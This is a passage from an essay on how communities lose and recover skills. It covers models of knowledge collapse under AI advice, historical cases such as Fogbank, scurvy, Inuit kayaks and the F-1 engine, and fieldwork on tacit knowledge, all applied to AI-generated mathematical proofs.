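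The effect of population size also depends on how a model defines a complex skill. In Henrich's model, harder skills are those that people copy less accurately. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found that population size matters much less under the economist Herbert Simon's definition, which Vaesen and colleagues describe in terms of how much the parts of something depend on one another. A long proof is complex in both senses, so it is unclear which version of the model would apply.

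### Peterson's shrinking range of ideas

Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, which first appeared in 2024, concerns the variety of what people know. It defines collapse as a "progressive narrowing" of "the set of information available to humans" (quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon*, 2026). Peterson assumes that people increasingly get their knowledge through AI systems, and that these systems favour what is common in their training data over what is unusual.

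*Doom Researching* (2026) describes a loop that narrows the range of knowledge. People mostly read material near the centre of that range, so their own writing moves closer to the centre too. Developers train the next models on that writing, which narrows the range again. If each round removed a tenth of the remaining range, only about 35% would be left after ten rounds. The loop weakens if enough people keep using older or more obscure sources and sharing what they find, which they will do only if they think it is worth the extra effort.

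This kind of collapse could happen in a research field even if no documents were lost. Several approaches to a problem might remain in the library while every student learned only the one that the AI system usually suggests. That would also reduce the kind of variety that Henrich's netmakers relied on to make improvements.

### How good advice can erode shared knowledge

Acemoglu and colleagues model a more drastic collapse, in which a community's general knowledge can disappear altogether. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge about a disease and specific knowledge about the patient. The model assumes that the specific knowledge is useless without the general kind. When doctors study a case, they learn about the patient and add a little to what the profession knows. Each doctor's contribution is too small to benefit that doctor noticeably, so doctors consider only their own cases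 when deciding how hard to study.

The AI system in the model gives doctors good advice about individual patients, so their decisions improve at first. But the advice also gives them less reason to study. The profession then gains less general knowledge, and what it already knows goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. When doctors have less general knowledge to apply, they benefit less from studying a case, so the next generation studies even less.

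The model measures general knowledge by its precision $X$, which is higher when the community's shared estimate is less uncertain. If one generation's study adds $E$ to this precision, and changes in the world add uncertainty $\Sigma^2$, the next generation inherits

$$X_{\text{next}} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{X+E} + \Sigma^2}$$

Suppose that $X$ is 5 and $\Sigma^2$ is 0.1. $X$ stays at 5 if each generation adds 5. If AI advice cuts this addition to 3, $X$ drops to about 4.4 in the next generation. If later generations also add 3, $X$ settles at about 4.2, still far from zero. It collapses completely only if people keep adding less as general knowledge declines.

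How sharply people cut back their effort depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage change in effort when the reward for a little more effort changes by 1%. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the critical value is 4. At that value, a 10% fall in that reward reduces effort by about 34%.

The number 4 comes from the case where very little general knowledge is left. If the stock of knowledge halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 6, people's actual effort falls to an eighth, so the stock keeps shrinking. With an elasticity of 2, their effort only halves, which is more than enough for the stock to recover.

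When the elasticity is below 4, therefore, a community that starts with any general knowledge ends up with some. Better AI advice lowers that amount, but would bring it close to zero only as the advice became almost perfectly accurate. When the elasticity is above 4, the community can become trapped at zero. If the advice is only moderately accurate, a community keeps much of its general knowledge only if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses it all. Once the advice passes a certain accuracy, a community loses all its general knowledge however much it had at the start.

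In the model, making advice more accurate beyond some point leaves people worse off in the long run, so a regulator could help them by making the advice less accurate. If the stock had already run low, the regulator would first withhold the advice until people had rebuilt the stock. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) calls deliberately imprecise AI politically and competitively infeasible in most cases. This seems right, since few patients would accept worse advice for the sake of future doctors. Acemoglu and colleagues also recommend better sharing of what people learn, which has no such drawback in the model.

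### Whether the collapse model fits a research field

*Cognitive Commons* also criticises the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge. That assumption looks badly out of date in mathematics, but Acemoglu and colleagues relax it in an extension of the model. There, AI can add findings of its own where they can be verified, as in formal proof. General knowledge then never falls to zero, although better personal advice still reduces it.

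This is only partly reassuring for mathematics. In the model, information is general knowledge if the community can use it to make better predictions, whether or not anyone can explain it. A formal proof that nobody understands would therefore add to the stock of general knowledge.

The incentives in research also differ from those in the model. Doctors add to general knowledge by accident, while mathematicians do it on purpose and get jobs and prizes for it. Mathematicians should therefore be less likely to stop adding to it as long as human work is rewarded, but those rewards could fall sharply if machines usually prove the theorems first.

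In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people who never overlap with the next. Real communities have older members who can pass on what they know. They could slow a collapse considerably, because a researcher who trained without AI may teach for another 30 years, but they would not prevent one unless younger researchers also learned enough to teach.

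In a 2025 model by Enrique Ide, which Acemoglu and colleagues cite, beginners spend less time working with experts when firms automate entry-level tasks, so they pick up less of the experts' tacit knowledge. This can reduce long-run growth, even though each firm gains from automating. The equivalent in mathematics would be a supervisor who gives routine lemmas to a machine instead of a student.

### Models of learning from AI

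*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models how people learn when an AI system combines their beliefs and feeds the result back to them. If the system updates too quickly, no weighting of its training data reliably improves learning across a wide range of conditions. Systems trained on data from one community or topic do improve learning, and replacing several of them with one global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing. By this account, a field may be better off with specialised AI systems than with one general model that everybody uses.

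Collins and colleagues start from an older puzzle called Rogers' paradox. Copying others takes less effort than finding things out, but copiers can pick up outdated information, so the spread of copying can leave the average person no better off than if everyone had learned alone. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarises their simulation, in which people can also copy an AI system that tracks the population's average. The paradox persists unless people who find that a copied answer has failed can relearn the matter themselves. In mathematics, this would require people who can still work out a proof without the machine and can tell when they need to.

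### The missing measurements

These models make it plausible that a community could lose knowledge without anyone behaving foolishly. In Henrich's model, learners copy the most skilled person they can find, and in Acemoglu's, doctors take good advice. The models are much less useful for predicting what will happen to a particular field, because small differences in their inputs can reverse the outcome.

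If $\alpha/\beta$ were 6 for some mathematical skill, about 230 learners could sustain it, but if the ratio were 8, it would take almost 1,700. A field with 1,000 learners would improve in the first case and decline in the second. Henrich hoped that experiments with real crafts would yield estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For research skills, one could start by comparing students' work with their teachers' over several academic generations.

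The elasticity of effort matters just as much in the other model, and *Cognitive Commons* points out that Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure it. One would need to know how much less mathematicians study when a machine can answer their questions, and whether they cut back further as their colleagues do.

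## Techniques that were lost when people stopped practising them

Historians and engineers have described techniques that people could once carry out and later could not. Four well-known cases involve a secret weapons material, the cure for scurvy, the kayaks of an Arctic people and the engine of the Moon rocket. Nobody has measured how fast a research community loses its skills.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that American submarines carry. A single plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it from 1975 until 1989, according to the Washington Examiner's 2009 magazine commentary *The Fog of War*. The plant's staff were the people who knew how to make it. After the last W76 was finished, the government no longer needed the plant. It decided in the early 1990s to end production, and later dismantled everything except a small pilot plant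 for test batches.

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed Fogbank again. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined what went wrong and reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that NNSA had kept few records of how Fogbank was made and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left.

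The agency saw the danger and planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant meanwhile, and look into a substitute material. GAO found that it did none of these properly. The new plant, the site's first manufacturing facility in 30 years, opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. The agency did less work in the pilot plant than it had intended, and stopped after 2003, when the money went to other weapons. It dropped the substitute early on, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Its own review of an earlier warhead had warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often a wrong assumption.

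In March 2007 engineers found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The problems cost $69 million, of which only $22 million was spent on solving them. Another $23 million went to developing the substitute after all, and $24 million to keeping an assembly plant in Texas on standby.

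Los Alamos National Laboratory explained the failure in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That's So Secret*, which retells the article, engineers reconstructed the process from historical records, but their Fogbank was purer than the original and did not work. The material depended on an impurity, and the original process had happened to leave enough of it behind. The original makers did not know the impurity mattered, so they never specified it or tested for it, and their records could not have mentioned it. The new team worked out how much of it the material needed and began to control it deliberately, and so came to understand Fogbank better than the people who had made it for 14 years.

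The agency denied that it had forgotten anything. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints the agency's statement that it "did not lose the recipe" and had met the usual difficulties of starting production from nothing, made worse by the retirement of experienced staff. That is hard to reconcile with the title of the Los Alamos article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, but the denial has some merit, since engineers did have a recipe of sorts and it was incomplete from the start. In another post that summer, the Center read the GAO report as evidence of poor planning and bad management. Better management would probably have exposed the problem while there was still time to solve it, but the engineers would still have had to discover something that nobody had ever known.

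### The cure for scurvy

People who go for months without vitamin C develop scurvy. Their gums rot, old wounds reopen, and without treatment they die. In 1747 James Lind, a surgeon on HMS *Salisbury*, divided twelve sailors with the disease into pairs and gave each pair a different remedy: cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, a spiced paste, or two oranges and a lemon a day. One of the men who ate the fruit was fit for duty after six days, and the other recovered better than anyone else in the trial.

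Lind published the result in *A Treatise of the Scurvy* (1753) without knowing why the fruit worked. He also recommended a syrup made by slowly heating the juice, which destroyed much of the vitamin. The Royal Navy did not issue lemon juice generally until 1795, after the physician Gilbert Blane and others had pressed for it. Scurvy admissions at the naval hospital at Haslar fell from 1,457 in 1780 to two in 1806.

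By then naval surgeons had verified, at least by the standards of their time, that lemon juice prevented scurvy, but they did not know why. Many doctors thought the acid was responsible. So the Navy had no obvious reason to worry when it switched around 1860 from Mediterranean lemons to limes from British colonies in the West Indies, because limes are at least as acidic. The change was also harder to notice because people called the juice of either fruit "lime juice". But fresh lime juice is only about a quarter as effective against scurvy as lemon juice, and after processing and storage the Navy's supply had very little effect.

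Sailors went on drinking their ration of lime juice, and for years nothing seemed wrong, because steamships had shortened most voyages and crews reached fresh food before they fell ill. Polar explorers went longer without fresh food. George Nares took plenty of lime juice to the Arctic in 1875, and about half of his men developed scurvy. An inquiry blamed him for sending out sledging parties without juice, although the men had been drinking it on board all winter. Other people began to doubt that juice had ever worked.

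By the end of the nineteenth century, some leading doctors believed that scurvy was poisoning from tainted tinned meat. Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition, which sailed in 1901, inspected its tins carefully and got scurvy anyway. The men recovered after they switched to fresh seal meat. Seal meat contains some vitamin C, but their recovery also fitted the tainted-meat theory, since they had stopped eating from tins. The theory had led them to a treatment that worked, which made it harder to see that the theory was wrong.

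Researchers began to recover the cure by luck in 1907, when Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, who were studying a different disease in Norway, fed guinea pigs on grain and found that they developed scurvy. Unlike most animals, guinea pigs cannot make their own vitamin C, so researchers could now test foods on them. In 1918 Harriette Chick's group at the Lister Institute in London found that lime juice was far weaker than lemon juice against scurvy. Her colleague Alice Henderson Smith searched the naval history and showed that the juice that had rid the fleet of scurvy came from lemons, which the navy had replaced with limes almost 60 years earlier. Chemists identified the vitamin in 1932.

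### The Polar Inuit

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, consider the Polar Inuit, or Inughuit, of northwest Greenland the best-documented case of a small, isolated group losing useful technology, ahead of the disputed example of Tasmania. The explorers Elisha Kane and Isaac Hayes, who spent winters with them in 1853 and 1861, reported that they had no kayaks, no bows and arrows, and no leisters, the three-pronged spears other Inuit used for fishing. Their snow houses also lacked the long entrance tunnels that kept other Inuit warm.

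Bows were hard to make for the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada, who had no springy wood, only driftwood, horn and antler. They made the bow short, thin from front to back and curved away from the archer, and lashed a web of sinew along its back to stop it from breaking. Someone who had seen such a bow but never helped make one would have little idea how tight the lashing should be or which piece of driftwood to pick.

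Boyd and colleagues trace the loss to an epidemic in the 1820s that killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and leisters (fishing spears). The group remembered these tools but could not recreate them, and had no old kayak to copy because survivors customarily buried the dead with their possessions. Without the tools, they could not hunt caribou, could hunt seals for only part of the year, and caught few of the plentiful fish in nearby streams.

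In about 1862 a group of Inuit arrived from Baffin Island, in Canada, and the Polar Inuit took up the missing tools at once. The Polar Inuit population had fallen while they lacked the tools, and it grew afterwards. Their kayaks around 1900 looked like the wide ones of Baffin Island rather than the slim ones of West Greenland, which supports the view that they had learned from the newcomers. Over the next half-century the design moved back towards the West Greenland type.

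The quick adoption is good evidence that the Polar Inuit had not abandoned the tools as useless. The cause of the loss is less certain. Some researchers blame a shortage of driftwood in a colder period, although that alone would not have stopped people making bows from other materials. The date is also in doubt. Walls, Knudsen and Larsen (2016), in *The Morris Bay Kayak*, re-examined the remains of a kayak found in the region in 1921. They argue that people there hunted from kayaks until shortly before the colonial period, but place the apparent loss before the 19th century. If that is right, an epidemic in the 1820s came too late to explain the loss, and the group went without kayaks for more than 40 years.

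The Polar Inuit were capable people, but they could not reinvent a boat they remembered. Boyd and colleagues compare them with the British expedition under Sir John Franklin, which became trapped in the ice near King William Island, in Arctic Canada, in 1846. Franklin's crew had a large library and spent two years where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for centuries, but they never learned to live there, and all of them died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He asked the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dogs, and he brought his crew through safely. Within a season or two, a few willing teachers could pass on skills that the Polar Inuit could not recover from memory and Franklin's crew could not get from books.

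### The F-1 engine

Five F-1 engines lifted each Saturn V, the rocket that carried astronauts to the Moon. Designers, machinists and welders at Rocketdyne and engineers at NASA knew how to build these engines. They stopped making them because the government cut the Moon programme short. The last Saturn V flew in 1973, and the people who had built the engines moved to other work, retired and died.

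NASA kept the plans for its Moon rockets, despite a popular story that it lost or destroyed them. Around 2012, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama were studying whether a new version of the rockets' F-1 engine could help to launch the agency's next large rocket. Lee Hutchinson reported in Ars Technica in 2013 that the engineers could read the drawings, but that the drawings did not fully describe the engines. Workers had built each engine by hand, making small adjustments that they kept in their heads or in personal notes. Rand Simberg, an aerospace consultant, had told the Washington Examiner in 2009 that much of the work on the Moon rockets "was more art than science".

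NASA engineers took apart an F-1 rocket engine that had been in storage for decades. They scanned the parts to make computer models, worked out how the parts fitted together, and in January 2013 fired a restored gas generator, the small burner that drives the engine's fuel pumps. They could do this because whole engines survived in warehouses and museums. With only the drawings, they would have had to rediscover by trial many adjustments that the drawings didn't record.

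The original builders did not understand everything about the F-1 rocket engine either. Early F-1s tended to explode because the burning fuel began to swirl and pulse inside the chamber. Engineers set off small bombs in running engines to start the pulsing, then changed the metal barriers around the fuel jets until the pulsing died away within about a tenth of a second. After around 2,000 full-scale tests, they had an arrangement that worked, but they could not calculate why it worked or whether a simpler one would do. Their successors have computer simulations that can help answer such questions.

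Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center relearned a good deal about the F-1 engine, but NASA did not then build new ones. Nobody has shown that a team today could build one that flies.

### Records, practice and causes

Poor records only partly explain these losses. They clearly slowed the Fogbank engineers, but NASA had the F-1 drawings, and the Navy had Lind's book and decades of hospital figures while its crews were falling ill. The Polar Inuit had never relied on written records.

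A break in practice best explains the loss of the kayaks, which one surviving kayak-maker with a pupil would probably have prevented. It also explains much of the trouble with the F-1, whose builders had tacit knowledge that they could have passed on at the workbench. It does not explain the scurvy case, because the Navy kept issuing juice and sailors kept drinking it, but the Navy had stopped checking that the juice worked. Someone could have repeated Lind's trial with lime juice in 1870, on a dozen sick sailors, in about a fortnight.

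The deeper problem with Fogbank and scurvy was that nobody understood why the original methods worked, so nobody could tell which changes were safe. Using a purer material in Fogbank looked like an improvement, and a doctor who thought acid cured scurvy would have expected limes to work as well as lemons. Experienced staff might have recognised the failed batches of Fogbank sooner, since the original makers had run into similar failures, but they could not have identified the cause.

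The same could happen to a drug or an alloy that an AI system finds and nobody can explain, because suppliers, factories and patients change. A formal proof has no ingredients that can spoil, so the F-1 engine is a closer comparison for mathematics. Its drawings all survived, as a formal proof would, but engineers still had to study the engine itself to learn what its builders had known.

The time needed to recover a technique depended heavily on what was left to learn from. The Polar Inuit had teachers and needed hardly any time. The engineers at Marshall had complete engines. The Fogbank team had some records and a pilot plant, and took about eight years from the decision to restart. Medical researchers had plenty of old reports about juice that did not reliably distinguish lemons from limes, and they could not make sense of these reports until they had an animal to test the juice on.

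### Damascus steel

Some famous losses were much smaller than their legends suggest. Damascus swords, which smiths in the Middle East forged from Indian steel, have a pattern like flowing water on the blade. Smiths had stopped making them by the 19th century and, according to the popular story, never passed on the secret of a steel that modern science cannot match.

In the 1990s the metallurgist John Verhoeven and the bladesmith Alfred Pendray made new blades with the same pattern and internal structure as ancient Damascus blades. In *The Key Role of Impurities in Ancient Damascus Steel Blades* (1998), written with William Dauksch, they traced the pattern to vanadium and similar elements in the ore, in amounts as small as a few thousandths of one per cent. These elements make hard particles line up in bands as the smith repeatedly heats and hammers the steel. The ancient blades were good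 for their time, but ordinary modern steels can outperform them.

Verhoeven and colleagues suggested that the craft may have ended because the mines that supplied the right ore ran out or became inaccessible. The smiths could then have taught every step correctly and still seen their pupils fail, much as the Fogbank engineers failed with a cleaner process. That part is conjecture, since no smith left an account of the trade's last years. But the blades can be explained without any secret treatment, and two people recovered the method by experiment.

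### How such cases come to be told

People tell these stories because they are striking and because they support an argument. NukeWatch, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, complains in *Curating the Stockpile* that supporters of new warheads used the loss of Fogbank to argue that the old ones could not be maintained. It concludes instead that officials only had to make Fogbank a priority. Retellings also exaggerate the details. The Washington Examiner describes $23 million spent on a substitute and then "an additional $69 million", which would total $92 million, but in GAO's breakdown the $23 million is part of the $69 million.

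A larger problem is that somebody later wanted all four of these techniques back. If the United States had retired the W76, no one would have tried to make Fogbank again or discovered the gap in the records. There may be many such gaps. A method that nobody has tried since 1950 may be easy to revive or impossible, and a lack of complaints doesn't show which.

Surviving examples also lead people to overestimate what was lost. Admirers of Roman concrete often compare harbours and domes that have lasted 2,000 years with today's cracked car parks, which leaves out the Roman buildings that collapsed. The basic recipe survived too, because the Roman architect Vitruvius described the mixture of lime and volcanic ash in a book that people still read.

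One could get a fairer picture by choosing 100 methods at random from an old technical handbook and asking present-day workers to carry them out. If they failed at 30, one would then have to ask how many of those anyone needed, and the answer might well be none. The Washington Examiner points out that nobody now knows how to kill and skin a mastodon, and that few people could write a program on punched cards.

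Keeping a skill alive also costs money. The Texas assembly plant spent $24 million in one year on standby, partly to maintain its technicians' skills. The government spent less than that, $22 million, on solving the production problems with Fogbank. Even at $5 million a year, keeping the old Fogbank plant ready from 1989 to 2000 would have cost $55 million. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the cost of the new plant and the value of the lost year. Still, letting the skill lapse and relearning it later may have been cheaper, though the officials who closed the plant could not have known that engineers would succeed.

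## Fieldwork on what written results fail to pass on

Most of the people who made Fogbank and built the F-1 engine were gone by the time anyone needed their knowledge. Sociologists have studied the same problem while the experts were still working, by following one laboratory's attempts to repeat what another had done.

### A laser that nobody could build from the journals

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at a much higher pressure than anyone else had managed. The laboratory had kept it secret since 1968. The device was small and cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. The sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He began interviewing their members in 1971, and later visited the five North American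 laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reported that nobody he spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Apart from the Canadian inventors, the laboratories he studied had each learned from a laboratory that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. Collins traced twelve of these links, and in four of them someone had moved between laboratories for a long period. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the laser.

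Secrecy was part of the reason. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what people publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Competing laboratories let visitors in and answered their questions but volunteered nothing.

The builders also did not know which features of their own lasers mattered. Collins gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A circuit diagram shows a wire from a capacitor to an electrode, but not how long the wire should be. People who worked from the diagram stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to work. Those who had seen a working laser built an awkward metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

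Experts could also insist on things that did not matter. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossible, and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

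Collins admits that a new field full of apparatus suited his argument unusually well, and he does not say that nobody could ever build the laser from publications. Journal articles were also improving. A later one gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, although one American laboratory phoned the authors to check the measurements before doing anything else. The study is good evidence that the early articles were inadequate, but weaker evidence that every article must be inadequate.

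### Twenty years to match a measurement

A piece of sapphire rings when struck, and its quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly the ringing dies away. If a crystal vibrates 40,000 times a second and has a Q of 400 million, the ringing takes about 37 minutes to fall to half its size, compared with less than five minutes for a Q of 50 million. Physicists wanted high-Q mirrors for detectors of gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space, because they add less noise.

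For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire. Groups at Stanford, Caltech, Perth and Glasgow could not get above about 50 million. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures, and others wondered whether the Russians had special crystals.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how the Glasgow group eventually succeeded. In the summer of 1998 some of its members spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading, but the Glasgow physicists became convinced that the Russian results were real because they had seen how carefully Checkhov worked, and because his predictions about what would improve the apparatus kept coming true.

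They kept trusting Checkhov even after he misinformed them about a crystal. He had left them one that he said had a high Q, but in three weeks of work, after trying 20 ways of hanging it, they got no higher than about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that the crystal was not as good as he had said. In June 1999 he returned with another crystal, and after a week's work they measured a Q of more than 100 million.

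To measure Q, physicists hang the crystal from a loop of thread in a vacuum, set it ringing and time how long the ringing takes to fade. Energy that leaks into the thread makes the Q look too low. The Glasgow group learned from Checkhov to use a very short thread, made of fine Chinese silk instead of piano wire. They also learned to grease it with lard or by running it behind an ear, and then found that some people's skin produced better grease than others'. Checkhov also saved time by pumping out less air for trial runs. The group's leader thought the most important lesson was patience. In the past they might have accepted a reading after a morning of similar results, while Checkhov would go on making tiny changes for days.

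Some of this was already in print. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues recommended pork fat and included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread. But readers could easily take the drawing for a rough sketch, and could not tell how much the fat mattered. Collins uses the term mismatched salience for cases like this, where the expert does not realise what the learner needs to be told and the learner does not know what to ask. A fuller account could have solved much of the problem, though the right amount of grease is hard to describe in words.

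Collins suggests that scientists also publish how difficult their work was. They might report that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven runs. A reader who had failed ten times would know that this was normal.

### The experimenters' regress

A TEA laser obviously worked if its beam made the laboratory wall smoke. Collins found no such sign that a detector worked when he studied the search for gravitational waves in the 1970s. Joseph Weber had claimed to detect the waves, and other physicists disputed his claim. To tell whether a detector worked, they needed to know whether it should be picking up waves, which they could find out only with a working detector.

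Collins calls this circle the experimenters' regress. When scientists disagree about the correct result, they cannot use the result to judge who did the experiment properly, so repeating the experiment does not settle the argument. In Weber's case, physicists had to persuade one another that he had made mistakes in his statistics and data handling.

This does not make the outcome arbitrary, because a mistake in statistics is a good reason to reject a claim. Scientists can also often test an instrument on something they already understand. The sapphire physicists had a further advantage because nearly every mistake in measuring Q makes the reading too low, so a high reading is hard to get by accident.

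In mathematics, a proof checker gives a sign of success nearly as clear as a smoking wall. Laboratory sciences often have no comparable test. If human chemists tried an AI system's reported method for making a new material and failed, they would not know whether the claim was false or their technique was poor, just like the Western physicists before 1998.

### Three ways to reproduce a result

Rerunning a check, deriving a result independently and doing the work unaided each show something different. When volunteers reran the Lean check on the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they gave more reason to trust the first check, but they didn't need to understand any of the proof's ideas.

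In a short report in July 1999, an Australian group said it had independently matched the Russian figures for sapphire, using a tungsten wire to hold the crystal. This is better evidence that sapphire has a high Q than another run on the Glasgow apparatus would have been, because a fault in one set-up would probably not affect the other. But two AI systems could independently confirm a theorem without any person learning how to prove it.

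The sapphire study also has an example of someone working without help, in this case from an expert rather than a machine. A member of the Glasgow group, who had been there during Checkhov's visits, went to Stanford and repeated the measurement on American sapphire with no Russian present. This showed that the skill had passed to somebody new, but the repeat was weaker as independent evidence, because someone who learned the method from Checkhov might also have learned any mistake in it.

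A journal that required AI results to be reproducible would therefore have to specify which kind of reproduction it meant. Rerunning a file usually takes the least effort, but it also does the least to help people keep their understanding of the field.

### Whether people could uninvent the bomb

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that people could partly uninvent nuclear weapons. If designers stopped practising and died without training successors, the designers' tacit knowledge would be lost, even though the physics would survive in textbooks. Anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to go through something like the original process of inventing them.

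A chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws on interviews with nuclear weapons designers at the American laboratories of Los Alamos and Livermore. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but said they still needed judgment to know when to trust them. They thought a newcomer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and found it impossible. The designers estimated that the United States had only about 50 to 70 experienced designers in the late 1980s.

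MacKenzie and Spinardi also studied countries that tried to copy an existing weapon. A spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb in 1945, but Soviet scientists took four years to build their own, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American project.

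The historical evidence is weaker than it looks. These countries also had to produce the nuclear material, so nobody can say how much of the delay came from missing know-how. Three countries also seem to have succeeded without much personal contact with an earlier programme, something none of Collins's British laser builders did.

MacKenzie acknowledges that many of the designers interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to say that their judgment depended on testing. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Most of those interviewed had also worked only on sophisticated weapons, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that their findings do not rule out someone making a crude device fairly quickly. People starting again would also know that such weapons could be built, which the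 first designers did not know. "Uninvented" is therefore too strong a word. The evidence supports only the claim that a lapse in practice would make the work slower and harder.

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, which made it possible to check part of the argument. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), by an anthropologist who spent six years at Los Alamos, describes staff who feared this kind of loss. Some joked that they were dinosaurs, and a senior engineer asked the anthropologist how to save a dying culture. But nearly 15 years after the last test, when many of the most experienced designers had left, the paper found the weapons programmes "remarkably healthy". The laboratories were planning to certify a new warhead without testing it. The paper attributes this partly to a community that still believed in its purpose and was working out new ways to justify its confidence.

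This counts against predictions of a rapid decline, but it does not fully test MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim. The laboratories had stopped testing but continued to practise, and they received several billion dollars a year to develop other methods. Without tests, outsiders also had difficulty judging whether the designers' confidence was justified. The argument still has supporters, including Ritchie (2023), who in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

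### A compiler and its documentation

The computer scientist Peter Naur found these problems in software too, even though a program has no physical parts and its text contains every instruction the computer follows. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes the case of a compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into instructions a machine can run. A team called group A had written a good compiler for a certain programming language, and group B wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger version of the language on a different computer. Group B received the annotated program, extensive written discussion of the design, and a promise of personal advice.

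Group B drew up plans for the additions and sent them to group A for review. In several important cases the plans ignored features of the existing design that would have supported the additions, although the documentation discussed those features at length. Group B instead proposed patches that would have worked but ruined the design's simplicity. Members of group A saw this immediately and suggested simple alternatives. With their help, group B produced the compiler it wanted.

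Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without any help from group A. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible but no longer did any good, because so many miscellaneous additions had built up around it.

Naur concludes that a programmer's main product is a "theory" of the program, a term he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the task it serves, justify each part, and see how best to change it. Heidari and Mohseni require similar abilities for a result to count as understood. Naur argues that nobody can fully write such a theory down, because it depends on recognising similarities that no list of rules captures.

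The case is an anecdote, and programs also deteriorate because people are in a hurry. But of these cases, it is the most similar to a formal proof. Lean can check every line of a proof, just as a computer could run every line of the compiler, but a mathematician who wants to extend the proof may not know which lines contain the main idea. They might add a special case when a small change to the central argument would have covered everything.

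### When the expert is a machine

Nobody can spend a week in an AI model's laboratory watching it work. But much of what group A gave group B was advice in words about particular proposals, which a model can also give, and to everyone at once. By contrast, one of the TEA laser's inventors told Collins that requests for talks and appearances had halted his development work for a year, during which he travelled 86,000 miles.

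Being able to ask unlimited questions helps less when people do not know what to ask. The Glasgow physicists had no reason to ask whether their thread was too long, and group B thought its plans were sound. A mathematician could avoid this problem by showing the model a plan for extending the model's proof and asking what was wrong with it, as group B did with group A. The model might give bad advice, but the mathematician could check it.

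People also persist longer when they know that success is possible. A physicist told Collins that starting a helium–neon laser takes so much patience that nobody would believe it worked unless they already knew. The Glasgow group needed a week in Moscow to gain that confidence. A formal proof provides it at once, because readers who get stuck know that the argument is sound and that they just haven't understood it.

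Once a company withdraws a commercial model, nobody can question it. In mathematics, a later model might explain the same proof just as well, because the proof survives. The loss would be more serious in a laboratory science if the withdrawn model had learned something from unrecorded failed experiments. Saved conversations would preserve only the answers to questions people had already thought to ask.

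Written work can pass on some of what a visit does if it shows where the author struggled. This is why Tao values the "natural friction" in human proofs. He fears that AI polishing removes it along with typos and muddled organisation, which he calls artificial friction and doesn't want to keep. He also finds that AI write-ups often dwell on trivial steps and rush through the new ones, or even obscure them. This misleads readers about where to concentrate, like the laboratory that struggled to machine electrodes when banister rail would have done.

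One remedy, suggested by Collins's proposal for reporting difficulty, is for AI companies to publish how many attempts each step of a proof took and which approaches failed. As Tao complains, companies often do not disclose even the total number of attempts. The figures might also mislead, because a step that takes a model a thousand attempts could be obvious to a person. Researchers could test whether the false starts help by giving one group of students a proof that includes them and another group the same proof without them, then asking both groups to prove a variation on it.

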